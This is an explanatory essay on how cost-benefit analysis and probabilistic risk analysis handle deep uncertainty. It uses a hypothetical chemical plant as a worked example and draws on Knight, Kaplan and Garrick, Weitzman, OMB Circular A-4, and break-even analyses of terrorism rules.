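# Decision-making under deep uncertainty: cost-benefit analysis compared with probabilistic risk analysis

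## What are cost-benefit analysis, probabilistic risk analysis and deep uncertainty?

Cost-benefit analysis and probabilistic risk analysis are two of the main quantitative methods governments use to decide what to do about dangerous activities. Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) adds up, in money, the costs and benefits of a measure for everyone it affects. It is called "social" CBA when the sum covers society rather than one firm. Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA), also called probabilistic risk assessment, models the chains of events that lead to harm and gives each a probability and a consequence. Economists mostly do CBA and engineers mostly do PRA, and a decision about a reactor or a chemical plant may draw on both.

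Cost-benefit analysis and probabilistic risk analysis both normally rely on probabilities, but some decisions have to be made without any. For example, a regulator may have to permit or forbid a new technology within the year. An accident could kill a great many people, there are no past accidents from which to estimate a probability, and experts can reject each other's estimates with equally good reasons. Waiting is also an option with its own risks, so it doesn't avoid the problem. To see what either method can still contribute in such cases, one has to know where it uses probabilities and for what purpose.

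### How a cost-benefit analysis works

An analyst starts from a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody took the measure. The baseline includes changes that would occur over time anyway, such as a plant's valves corroding over the next ten years. The analyst then lists the options and works out how each would change things for everyone affected, compared with the baseline.

Next the changes have to go into money. The usual yardstick is willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to have a change (or, for a change for the worse, the least that the person would accept to put up with it). Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, write the sum out formally. For each person i and policy a, they find the change in wealth that would make the status quo exactly as good in that person's eyes as the policy. They call it EV, for "equivalent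 variation", and the social value of the policy is the total over all persons:

W(a) = Σᵢ EVᵢ(a)

This is close to willingness to pay but not identical. Adler and colleagues point out that a ranking based on willingness to pay can put a policy below one that leaves somebody worse off and nobody better off, which cannot happen with their version.

A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they are not required to. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, therefore objects to any weighing of total risks against total benefits. His example is a polluting factory whose economic benefits to a whole country outweigh its health risks, but whose neighbors bear all of those risks and receive a small share of the benefits. Practitioners partly concede the point. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes benefit-cost analysis as one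 of many inputs into a policy decision, and says it typically needs to be accompanied by information on who gains and who loses.

To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which a person trades wealth against a small change in the risk of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is $10 million ($100 divided by 1/100,000). The VSL isn't what anyone would pay to escape certain death, or the worth of any particular person.

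Official figures are similar in size. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update. Richer people will pay more for safety, so a VSL based strictly on individual behaviour would rise with wealth, but agencies almost always use one figure for everyone. Adler and colleagues mention that US officials refused to use a higher figure even for airline passengers, a richer group who would have borne the costs and received the benefits of the rule. Varying the VSL by age is also contentious. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to double the VSL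 for children, and a comment from the economist W. Kip Viscusi that the approach had no sound rationale.

Costs often come now and benefits later, so the analyst discounts future benefits. A benefit that arrives t years from now is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)ᵗ today, where r is the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, part of the British government's manual for appraising public spending, lists a discount factor for each year.

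The discount rate mixes facts with moral judgements. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) gives the formula behind the British rate as r = δ + μg + L, where δ is pure impatience (0.5%), μ reflects how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer (1), g is the expected growth of consumption per head (2%), and L allows for upheavals that could wipe out the benefits (1%). Together these give a rate of 3.5%. The government lowered the headline rate to 3% after the review (University of York, 2026), which raises the present value of £1 million due in thirty years from about £356,000 to about £412,000.

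A measure's net present value is the sum of its discounted benefits minus the sum of its discounted costs. A measure passes if this value is positive, and among competing options the analyst recommends the one with the highest value. When a benefit is uncertain, the analyst uses its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cost-benefit analysis does not produce these probabilities, so the analyst has to get them from another source.

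### How a probabilistic risk analysis works

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analyst lists every scenario they can think of, giving each a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole list of triplets (s, p, x). Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, think this definition is too narrow for a technology such as artificial intelligence, but they still call it the foundation of quantitative risk analysis.

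A hypothetical chemical plant illustrates the procedure. The pressure in a vessel rises past its design limit once in a hundred years, on average. A relief valve should then open and vent the gas safely, but it fails 1 time in 10 and the vessel bursts. The escaping gas ignites 1 time in 5, and the explosion kills ten people.

Engineers draw such a sequence as an event tree, which starts from the initiating event and forks wherever there are two possible outcomes. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

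| After the overpressure | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Valve opens | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |
| Valve fails, gas does not ignite | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008 | 0 |
| Valve fails, gas ignites | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 10 |

Engineers can estimate the valve's 1 in 10 chance of failure by counting failures in test records, if they have them. Otherwise they can draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to its causes. Suppose the valve fails if it has rusted shut or if a maintenance crew has left it cut off from the vessel, and each has a probability of 1 in 20. Either cause is enough, so the tree joins them with an "or". If they are independent, the probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.05 − (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0975, or about 1 in 10. Where a failure requires two things to go wrong together, the tree joins them with an "and", and the engineers multiply the probabilities.

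So the plant explodes with a frequency of 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years, and the expected number of deaths is 0.002 a year. Many analysts would report the second number as "the risk", and Hansson describes the product of probability and severity as the word's standard meaning in professional risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence. A plant that kills one worker every 500 years also has 0.002 expected deaths a year, but few people would call the two situations the same.

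One proposal is to report risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The best-known examples come from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear accidents that plotted deaths from air crashes and dam failures in this form. This approach is still not universal. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes, but Troxell and colleagues were still warning in 2026 that a single risk value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones.

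### From a risk to the value of a measure

A CBA of the same plant, using a VSL of $10 million, puts the loss of life in an explosion at $100 million. At 0.0002 explosions a year, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. (This ignores injuries and damage to the plant, which a real analysis would add.) The owner could fit a second relief valve for $10,000 a year. If the valves fail independently, both fail 1 time in 100, which reduces the explosion frequency to 0.00002 a year and the expected loss to $2,000 a year. The second valve therefore saves $18,000 a year at a cost of $10,000 a year. Over twenty years, at a discount rate of 3%, its net present value is about $119,000.

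The owner would learn from the PRA alone that the plant explodes on average once in 5,000 years, but not whether to buy the valve. A PRA describes a risk, but deciding on a measure also requires valuing it, as a CBA does. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes one on only in return for something, and only if the same benefit isn't available more safely and the danger can't be reduced cheaply. They saw risk analysis as an input to a decision that also weighs costs and benefits. The CBA in turn needed the probabilities 0.0002 and 0.00002. Analysts of a safety measure often take such probabilities from a PRA, run once with the measure and once without, but they can also use other sources, such as accident statistics for road safety.

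The CBA uses only the expected number of deaths from the risk analysis, so the shape of the risk curve, which Kaplan and Garrick were keen to keep, no longer affects the result. The plant that kills ten people every 5,000 years and the plant that kills one every 500 both show a loss of $20,000 a year. Adler and colleagues prove more generally that, with expected deaths held constant, CBA assigns no value to making a mass-casualty accident less likely, although people widely regard such accidents as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

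Mistakes in the risk analysis, however, carry over in full to the cost-benefit analysis. If a maintenance crew that leaves one valve cut off always does the same to the other, both valves are out of action at least 1 time in 20, however good the new one is. The saving then falls to about $9,000 a year, which no longer covers the $10,000 cost, so the recommendation reverses. The analyst can cause this reversal just by drawing the tree differently, without revising the failure rate of either valve.

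### What makes uncertainty deep

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction from which much of the later discussion descends. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. (This is a different use of "risk" from the engineers' list of triplets. Decision theorists follow Knight when they speak of decisions "under risk", with known probabilities, and decisions "under uncertainty".)

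Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on whether a case belongs to a class. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die, and an insurer can estimate the chance that a house burns down this year by counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method. He forms an estimate, and probably also a feeling about how good it is, but Knight held that there is no valid basis for grouping his case with others. Someone could count successful and unsuccessful factory extensions, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the ratio, because the factories have so little in common.

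Knight thought the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was a matter of degree, with fire insurance near one end and wholly unique judgements near the other. He also conceded that it makes no practical difference to a person facing a single case whether the uncertainty is measurable. A firm can pool many measurable risks and turn the losses into a predictable cost, but a single case offers nothing to pool. This concession matters because decisions about catastrophes tend to be single cases. Knight gives good grounds for doubting that a stated probability has a foundation, but he does not show that someone who has to act once should ignore it.

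The term "deep uncertainty" comes from work on long-range policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the US research institute RAND, applied it to situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects the driving forces to the future, the probability distributions for the model's inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, limited the definition to the model and the probabilities. This shorter definition is more useful for comparing cost-benefit analysis with probabilistic risk analysis, because a disagreement over values calls for a different remedy from a missing probability.

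Unlike Knight's definition, this one includes uncertainty about the model. The maintenance crew was a small example, and World3 is a much larger one. World3 is the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome, in which economic growth outruns the earth's resources and then collapses. Economists objected that World3 had no prices. In a real market, a scarce resource becomes more expensive, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Better estimates of the model's inputs would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which relationships belonged in the model. Lempert and colleagues add that people can check a model's structure against results when its predictions come due every week, but not when it forecasts the far future.

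Deep uncertainty also differs from a shortage of data. Suppose the engineers have tested the relief valve ten times and it has failed once. If they started with no view about its failure rate, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives a 90% probability that the rate lies between about 3% and 36%. That range is wide, but everyone can calculate it and knows that more trials would narrow it. After a hundred trials and ten failures, the range is about 6% to 16%.

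Kaplan and Garrick argued that scarce data are a reason to use probabilities, in reply to people who say the data are too poor for them. They defined a frequency as what repeated trials would show and a probability as a measure of a state of knowledge. In their approach, an analyst who is unsure of the frequencies draws a family of risk curves, each with a stated level of confidence. They also held, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities.

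This seems right for the valve, where the engineers agree about what counts as a trial and what the trials are evidence for. Without that agreement, Jaynes's principle has much less force, since people who use different models will read the same evidence differently. Lempert and colleagues found that climate policy lacked such agreement. Analysts had asked leading experts for probability distributions, run them through models of the economy and the climate, and averaged over the resulting futures. This yielded insights, for instance into the trade-off between early and delayed action. But experts consistently underestimate how often the future will surprise them, so consulting more experts does not solve the problem. Interested parties can also see which assumptions favour which policy, and choose their probabilities to match.

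That last habit blurs the line between deep uncertainty and disagreement about values, though the two can still be distinguished. Two people may both accept that the plant explodes once in 5,000 years but dispute whether its owners may expose the neighbours to that risk at all. Their dispute involves no uncertainty, so studying the valves further won't resolve it. Similarly, replacing the $10 million in the example with the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million raises the second valve's saving from $18,000 to $25,560 a year without changing any of the probabilities.

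Standard CBA has no way to represent deep uncertainty. Lempert writes that analysts usually assume a single joint probability distribution can describe everything they are unsure of. He warns that where this assumption is false, decision-makers may become overconfident and choose options that fail when events unfold differently than expected, and opponents of a policy can attack the forecast instead of the policy.

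Suppose the plant is to run a reaction that nobody has tried at full scale. One engineer's model predicts an explosion once in 500 years, another's predicts one in 500,000 years, and neither engineer can refute the other. If a second valve would still prevent nine explosions in ten, it would save $180,000 a year under the first model and $180 under the second, against a cost of $10,000. Averaging the two savings gives about $90,000, a figure that neither engineer believes and that comes almost entirely from the more pessimistic model. The analyst might do better to calculate how likely an explosion must be for the valve to pay for itself (break-even analysis), to report the strength of knowledge alongside each engineer's estimate, or to try a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

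## What does cost-benefit analysis do when probabilities cannot be estimated?

Economists can still do a cost-benefit analysis without a defensible probability. They can use their own best guess, vary it over a range, present scenarios without assigning them probabilities, calculate how likely the harm would have to be for the measure's benefits to exceed its costs, or recommend waiting for better information. Each of these options rests on assumptions, some of which are as hard to defend as the missing probability.

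The plant with the untried reaction can serve as a test case. Suppose the two engineers agree about the relief valves and about how often escaping gas ignites, so that their whole dispute concerns f, the number of times a year the pressure will pass its design limit. The pessimist expects this once in 10 years (f = 0.1) and the optimist once in 10,000 years (f = 0.0001). With the valve failure rates, ignition chance and VSL used earlier, a second valve saves

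f × (0.1 − 0.01) × 0.2 × $100 million = f × $1.8 million a year

and costs $10,000 a year. The saving is again $180,000 for the pessimist and $180 for the optimist.

### Guesses, ranges and scenarios

The analyst can use their own degree of belief in each engineer's model as a probability. The second valve then passes the cost-benefit test if the pessimist's model gets a weight of more than about 5.5%, so an analyst who is 90% sure that the danger is negligible should still recommend it. An analyst who gives the pessimist's model a weight of 1% gets an expected saving of only about $2,000 and should reject the valve. It is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing 6% over 1%.

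This approach also assumes that one of the two engineers is right. The law professor Daniel Farber (2022) doubts such assumptions in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, arguing that two available models with completely different implications are a sign that nobody understands the process, so the truth may differ from both.

Sensitivity analysis avoids committing to one guess by changing one input at a time and checking how much the result changes. Raising the VSL from $10 million to $14.2 million increases the second valve's saving by 42%, whereas moving f across the engineers' range multiplies it by a thousand. The owner therefore has little reason to argue about the VSL until somebody knows more about f. The analyst still has to choose a range for each input, and a range that is too narrow will make a fragile result look robust. Changing the inputs also leaves the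 event tree unchanged, so an analyst who had overlooked the maintenance crew that cuts off both valves would not discover the mistake this way.

The analyst can also present the scenarios side by side without weighting them. The second valve brings a net gain of $170,000 a year if the pessimist is right and a net loss of $9,820 if the optimist is. This accurately describes what the two engineers know, but it gives the owner no recommendation. The results also depend heavily on who picks the scenarios. If the analyst adds a third one with an overpressure every year, the largest possible gain rises to $1.79 million, although nobody has learned anything new about the reaction.

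### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the analyst solves for the probability at which the expected benefit equals the cost. The second valve pays for itself when f × $1.8 million equals $10,000, which gives f ≈ 0.0056, or one overpressure every 180 years. The owner then only needs to know whether f is above or below this value. If the valve cost $100 a year, the break-even frequency would be once in 18,000 years, and both engineers would recommend buying it despite their different estimates. At $10,000, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so they still disagree, but only the question of whether f exceeds 0.0056 matters to the decision.

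Following a 2004 law, for example, the US government proposed the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative rule that US citizens entering by land from countries such as Canada and Mexico show a passport, a new passport card or a trusted-traveller card. The border agency could estimate what the rule would cost but not how many attacks it would prevent. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) therefore asked how much terrorism the rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. This RAND working paper later became a journal article (Willis and LaTourrette, 2008).

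Consultants had estimated that the agency's preferred version would cost $360 million a year, counting the price of the documents, the trips people would no longer make, and the government's spending at the border. To estimate the losses from terrorism, LaTourrette and Willis used a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. It combined dozens of types of attack with several thousand targets, and used physical modelling to calculate the damage from each attack. The probabilities came from experts, whom the firm consulted twice a year about terrorists' intentions and capabilities. On its standard settings, the model gave an expected 450 deaths and $1.3 billion of property losses a year.

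LaTourrette and Willis divided the rule's annual cost by the expected annual loss from terrorism. They called the result the "critical risk reduction", which is the share of those losses that the rule must prevent to break even. They repeated the calculation with different ways of valuing casualties and with risk levels of half and twice the standard estimate.

| How casualties are valued | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Twice the standard risk |
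|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost output only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| Willingness to pay, VSL of $3 million | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| Quality of life, VSL of $6 million | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

They regarded the top row as an upper bound because it omits pain and suffering. The other rows give a requirement of roughly 7% to 13% on the standard risk estimate.

The study still relied on estimated probabilities. It had two unknowns, how much terrorism to expect and how much of it the rule would stop, and the break-even calculation could solve for only one of them. LaTourrette and Willis relied on the insurers' experts for the expected amount of terrorism. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, so 450 expected deaths a year is equivalent to an attack of that size every six or seven years. Few people could have said with confidence in 2007 whether that was too high. The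 range from half to double was not based on evidence about how wrong the experts might be, since LaTourrette and Willis wrote that the overall uncertainty was difficult to characterize.

LaTourrette and Willis also tried a version that needs no overall risk estimate, in which they divided the cost of the rule by the loss from one particular disaster. The model's 740 nuclear scenarios had an average loss of $42 billion. With that loss and a somewhat higher cost estimate of $425 million a year, the rule would cover its cost if it prevented one nuclear detonation every 100 years. For the largest loss, $625 billion, preventing one about every 1,400 years would be enough. They thought this method was better suited to measures against one type of weapon or target than to a general border rule, because terrorists who meet an obstacle can switch to another kind of attack.

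They concluded that a break-even analysis establishes what a regulation needs to achieve, but not what it will achieve. Someone still has to judge whether checking documents at land crossings could plausibly prevent a tenth of all terrorism losses in the United States, given that it would do nothing about attackers already in the country.

The threshold also depends on the analyst's other assumptions. If the maintenance crew tends to cut off both valves at once, the second valve saves only about f × $900,000 a year, and the break-even frequency rises from once in 180 years to once in 90. LaTourrette and Willis also point out that the test uses expected losses, so a measure that caps the worst losses can fail the test and still be justified if those losses are irreversible.

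Finally, people may be unable to say whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The decision then depends on what the owner has to prove. An owner who has to show that the valve is worthwhile won't buy it, but will buy it if they have to justify going without one.

### The value of waiting

The analyst can also recommend delaying the decision. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, cites the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on when waiting has value. The cost of acting must be at least partly sunk, meaning that the investor can't fully recover it after a change of mind. The future rewards must also be uncertain, and the investor must have some freedom over the timing.

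The owner has little reason to wait if the second valve costs $10,000 a year and the payments can be stopped. Suppose instead that the valve costs $400,000 to install and has no resale value, that the plant will run for twenty years, and that a year of laboratory trials would show which engineer is right. If the optimist is right, installing the valve now wastes nearly all of the $400,000. If the pessimist is right, a year without the valve adds $180,000 to the expected loss. With equal weights on the two engineers and no discounting, waiting avoids about $200,000 of expected waste and adds $90,000 of expected loss. The difference of roughly $110,000 is the option value, which is the gain from postponing the choice until the trial results are known.

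This calculation needed a weight for each engineer's model, so it still depends on the missing probability. Waiting is better here only if the pessimist's model has a weight below about 69%.

It also assumes that the owner will learn something in the meantime. Watching the plant run for a year would teach very little, since even the pessimist expects about nine years in ten without an overpressure. After twenty uneventful years, someone who began with equal weights would still give the pessimist a weight of about 12%, more than twice the 5.5% at which a valve costing $10,000 a year pays for itself.

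Irreversible harm can reverse the argument. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that if a development would permanently destroy something, the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay it. The plant's owner can't recover money spent on the valve, but nobody can bring back ten dead people either. The analyst's recommendation therefore depends on the choice of baseline. The same reasoning supports postponing the valve if the reaction is going ahead anyway, and postponing the reaction if it is not.

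### What the US government tells its agencies to do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules, instructs US agencies on regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. The 2003 version includes several of the methods above. OMB expects a formal analysis with probability distributions for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more. Where an agency can't quantify an important benefit, OMB suggests a "threshold" analysis, which it also calls break-even analysis. Agencies may also count a lost chance to learn more as a cost of acting immediately, provided they look carefully at the harm that delay might do.

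If the science is too uncertain to support probabilities, OMB allows an agency to present separate scenarios without assigning them numerical probabilities, along with any information that helps to judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty affects the conclusion about net benefits, OMB says the agency should consider doing more research before making the rule, especially where the investment is large or irreversible.

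Farber objects that OMB does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards. He thinks the passage may have been behind the state of the art even in 2003. He warns that agencies seeking rigour will push possible catastrophes to the margins of the analysis, although these catastrophes may matter far more than everything the agencies can quantify.

Farber proposed replacement wording in a post on the blog Legal Planet, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, adapting it from the federal guidelines for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know. An agency would have to state openly that it cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, summarize the credible evidence, and evaluate the outcome by generally accepted methods. Unlikely catastrophes would count as long as the case for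 them was not "pure conjecture". The agency would also have to explain how it designed its scenarios, and could use a formal decision rule to compare them. (Farber's own preference is for alpha-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases.)

Farber accepts that decision science has no agreed solution for uncertain catastrophes, and asks mainly that agencies explain which technique they used and why. This modest demand would do more to improve the record of a decision than to settle it, but it would make it harder for agencies to leave a catastrophe out of the analysis just because nobody could quantify it.

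In November 2023 OMB announced a revised circular that superseded the 2003 text. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version ran to more than 90 pages and applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, and OMB did so in February. Cordes, a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the 2003 text still gives useful guidance but could have been improved. The 2003 text remains in force in late 2026, so Farber's 2022 criticism again applies to the current guidance.

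### The dismal theorem

All of these methods assume that the analyst can estimate the size of the loss. This is easy for the plant, where an explosion kills ten people. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined the case where the loss has no credible upper limit. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

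He first asks how much people today should give up to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption. The answer depends on how poor the descendants are. In a standard economic model, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to a society with consumption C, where today's consumption equals 1 and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption as to people today, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.

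The analyst then multiplies each of these values by its probability and adds the results. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90% of consumption, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 99%, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 99.9%, and so on. These outcomes contribute 0.1, 1 and 10 to the sum. Each outcome is ten times less likely than the one before but matters a hundred times more, so the sum grows without limit. If each were a thousand times less likely instead, the contributions would shrink and the sum would be finite. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, as in the first example.

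Weitzman expects a fat tail because people have to learn about the world from limited data. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve with a known spread, very bad outcomes would be rare enough for the sum to stay finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to keep the sum finite.

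Climate change was his example. From 22 published studies, he put the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C at about 5%, and by more than 10°C at about 1%. Climate scientists have since narrowed that range. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considered 2°C to 5°C very likely. But as Farber notes, the IPCC could not identify a robust range for the economic damage that a given amount of warming would do.

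To keep the expected loss finite, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on human survival. The expected loss still grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero, but he did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, responded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) and an earlier paper by pointing out that the theorem requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption has absurd consequences, because a society that accepted it would pay almost anything to remove even a minute chance of losing all its consumption, whether from an asteroid or from climate change. Nordhaus also ran his own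 climate-economy model with extreme settings. It produced a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive, the damage was very severe and governments did nothing, whereas real governments could cut emissions if they saw disaster coming.

Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) argues that if there is a limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, the expected loss is finite even under a fat-tailed distribution. A thin-tailed distribution can then sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

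The critics are right about the infinity, but the finite answers depend almost entirely on where the analyst stops counting, and there are no observations to settle that. In the example above, stopping at a 99% loss of consumption gives a total of 1.1, stopping at 99.9% gives 11.1, and stopping at 99.99% gives 111.1. Nordhaus's point about learning is a better reply, though it works only for dangers that develop slowly enough for people to respond. He did not dismiss the tail either. In a passage that Farber quotes, he compares each year's emissions to a spin of a roulette wheel and recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid the game, but he admits that it is difficult to say how large the premium should be.

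Break-even analysis has the same problem. The analyst calculates the break-even probability by dividing the cost of a measure by the loss it would prevent, so if the loss could be ten times larger, the break-even probability could be ten times smaller.

### Discipline or false precision?

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticized how experts assess risks but still defended a reformed cost-benefit analysis, notably in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). A government that abandons the calculation still has to choose, and will probably do so by intuition or under political pressure, without stating its trade-offs. When the assumptions are written down, opponents can challenge them one by one. She wanted analysts to produce several versions of each analysis with different ethical weights, so that the public could see how far the answer depended on values.

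Critics object that this is false precision, because a definite figure makes people more confident than the evidence allows. Even defenders of cost-benefit analysis worry about this. Cordes objected to the default discount rate of 1.7% in OMB's 2023 draft because the uncertainties were too large to justify a single value to one decimal place. The average saving of $90,000 for the second valve is a worse example, since it hides estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

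The charge that cost-benefit analysis overstates certainty can also lead an agency to stop putting a money value on benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule on gas turbine emissions in which EPA announced that it would stop monetizing the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for alternative techniques. EPA said that comparing costs with these values had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. It would still estimate the reduction in emissions, but critics accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. The article considers much of this criticism political, because the Clean Air Act has EPA set air standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits.

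Whether or not the law allows it, leaving out an uncertain benefit while keeping the cost in dollars is a poor way to avoid false precision, because readers can easily take the missing figure for zero. EPA could have given a wide range for the benefit, or calculated how much health benefit each ton of avoided pollution would have to bring for the rule's benefits to match its costs.

Shrader-Frechette's argument is therefore stronger when the analyst reports what would have to be true for a measure to be worthwhile than when the analyst reports a single net benefit. The plant's owner, for example, can safely ignore the $90,000 but learns something useful from the break-even frequency of once in 180 years. To use it, the owner needs a risk analyst to judge whether the new reaction will cause an overpressure more or less often than that.

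## What does probabilistic risk analysis do when probabilities cannot be estimated?

A risk analyst who has no defensible frequency for the plant's new reaction can still give the owner a range, a distribution or the pooled opinion of several experts, and state how much knowledge supports it. None of these adds evidence, though. In nuclear power and spaceflight, where analysts can now compare early estimates with experience, those estimates were overconfident.

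### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if everybody knew that the pressure passes its limit once in 100 years on average, they still couldn't say whether it would happen next year. Risk analysts call this uncertainty aleatory, after the Latin for dice. The engineers' dispute about f, the yearly number of overpressures, comes from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that further evidence can reduce.

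The difference matters when there are many plants. If 100 plants ran the reaction and everyone knew that f was 0.025, they could expect two or three overpressures a year, and good and bad luck would largely cancel out. If f is either 0.05 or 0.0001 and nobody knows which, the 100 plants will have either about five overpressures a year or about one a century. Building more plants doesn't average out this uncertainty, because a mistake about the reaction applies to all of them.

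Analysts partly choose where to draw the line between chance and ignorance. In *Risk analysis and management*, the risk researcher Terje Aven gives the example of the yearly probability of a fatal accident at a production facility. Interpreted as a frequency, this is the share of similar facilities that would have such an accident in a year. But someone has to decide whether "similar" covers only the buildings, procedures and training, or also the safety culture or the private lives of the staff. Aven remarks that analysts seldom specify this.

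### Four ways to express a lack of knowledge

Suppose the two engineers discuss their estimates, and the pessimist lowers theirs from one overpressure in 10 years to one in 20. Both now accept that f lies between 0.0001 and 0.05. If the existing valve still fails 1 time in 10 and the gas ignites 1 time in 5, the explosion frequency is f × 0.02.

| | Lowest f | Original single figure | Highest f |
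|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressures per year | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Explosions per year | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Average time between explosions | 500,000 years | 5,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Yearly saving from a second valve | $180 | $18,000 | $90,000 |

The accident frequency spans a factor of 500. If the valve's failure rate could also be anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the range would widen to a factor of 2,000, from one explosion in a million years to one in 500 years.

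An analyst who uses probability intervals stops here and reports both ends. The method can also handle uncertainty about how failures are connected. If each of two valves fails 1 time in 10, the probability that both fail is between 0 (they never fail together) and 0.1 (they always do). The figure of 0.01 used earlier holds only if they fail independently. With intervals, the engineers don't have to claim more than they know, but the break-even frequency of 0.0056 falls inside the range for f, so the owner still has no answer.

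A Bayesian analyst would give a single probability, as a degree of belief. Aven explains that giving an event a probability of 40% means being as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which four balls out of ten are red. An engineer who thinks the two ends of the range equally likely should put the chance of an overpressure next year at about 2.5%. On this reading there is no true probability to get wrong, so the engineer can always give a figure. But the decision again depends on how likely each end is judged to be. A colleague who gives the upper end only a 1 in 10 chance gets 0.5%, just below the break-even point.

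Kaplan and Garrick's approach puts a probability distribution over the possible values of f, but two people with no opinion about f might choose different distributions. One might treat all values from 0.0001 to 0.05 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.025 and an 89% chance that f exceeds the break-even value. The other might spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten, so that f is as likely to lie between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01. The average is then 0.008, and the chance of exceeding the break-even value is 35%. The second valve passes the cost-benefit test either way, but its expected saving is $45,000 a year in the first case and $14,500 in the second. Aven also objects that a full analysis would need a distribution over every input and every possible model, which is impossible, so analysts pick a few inputs and the resulting spread reflects only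 part of what they don't know.

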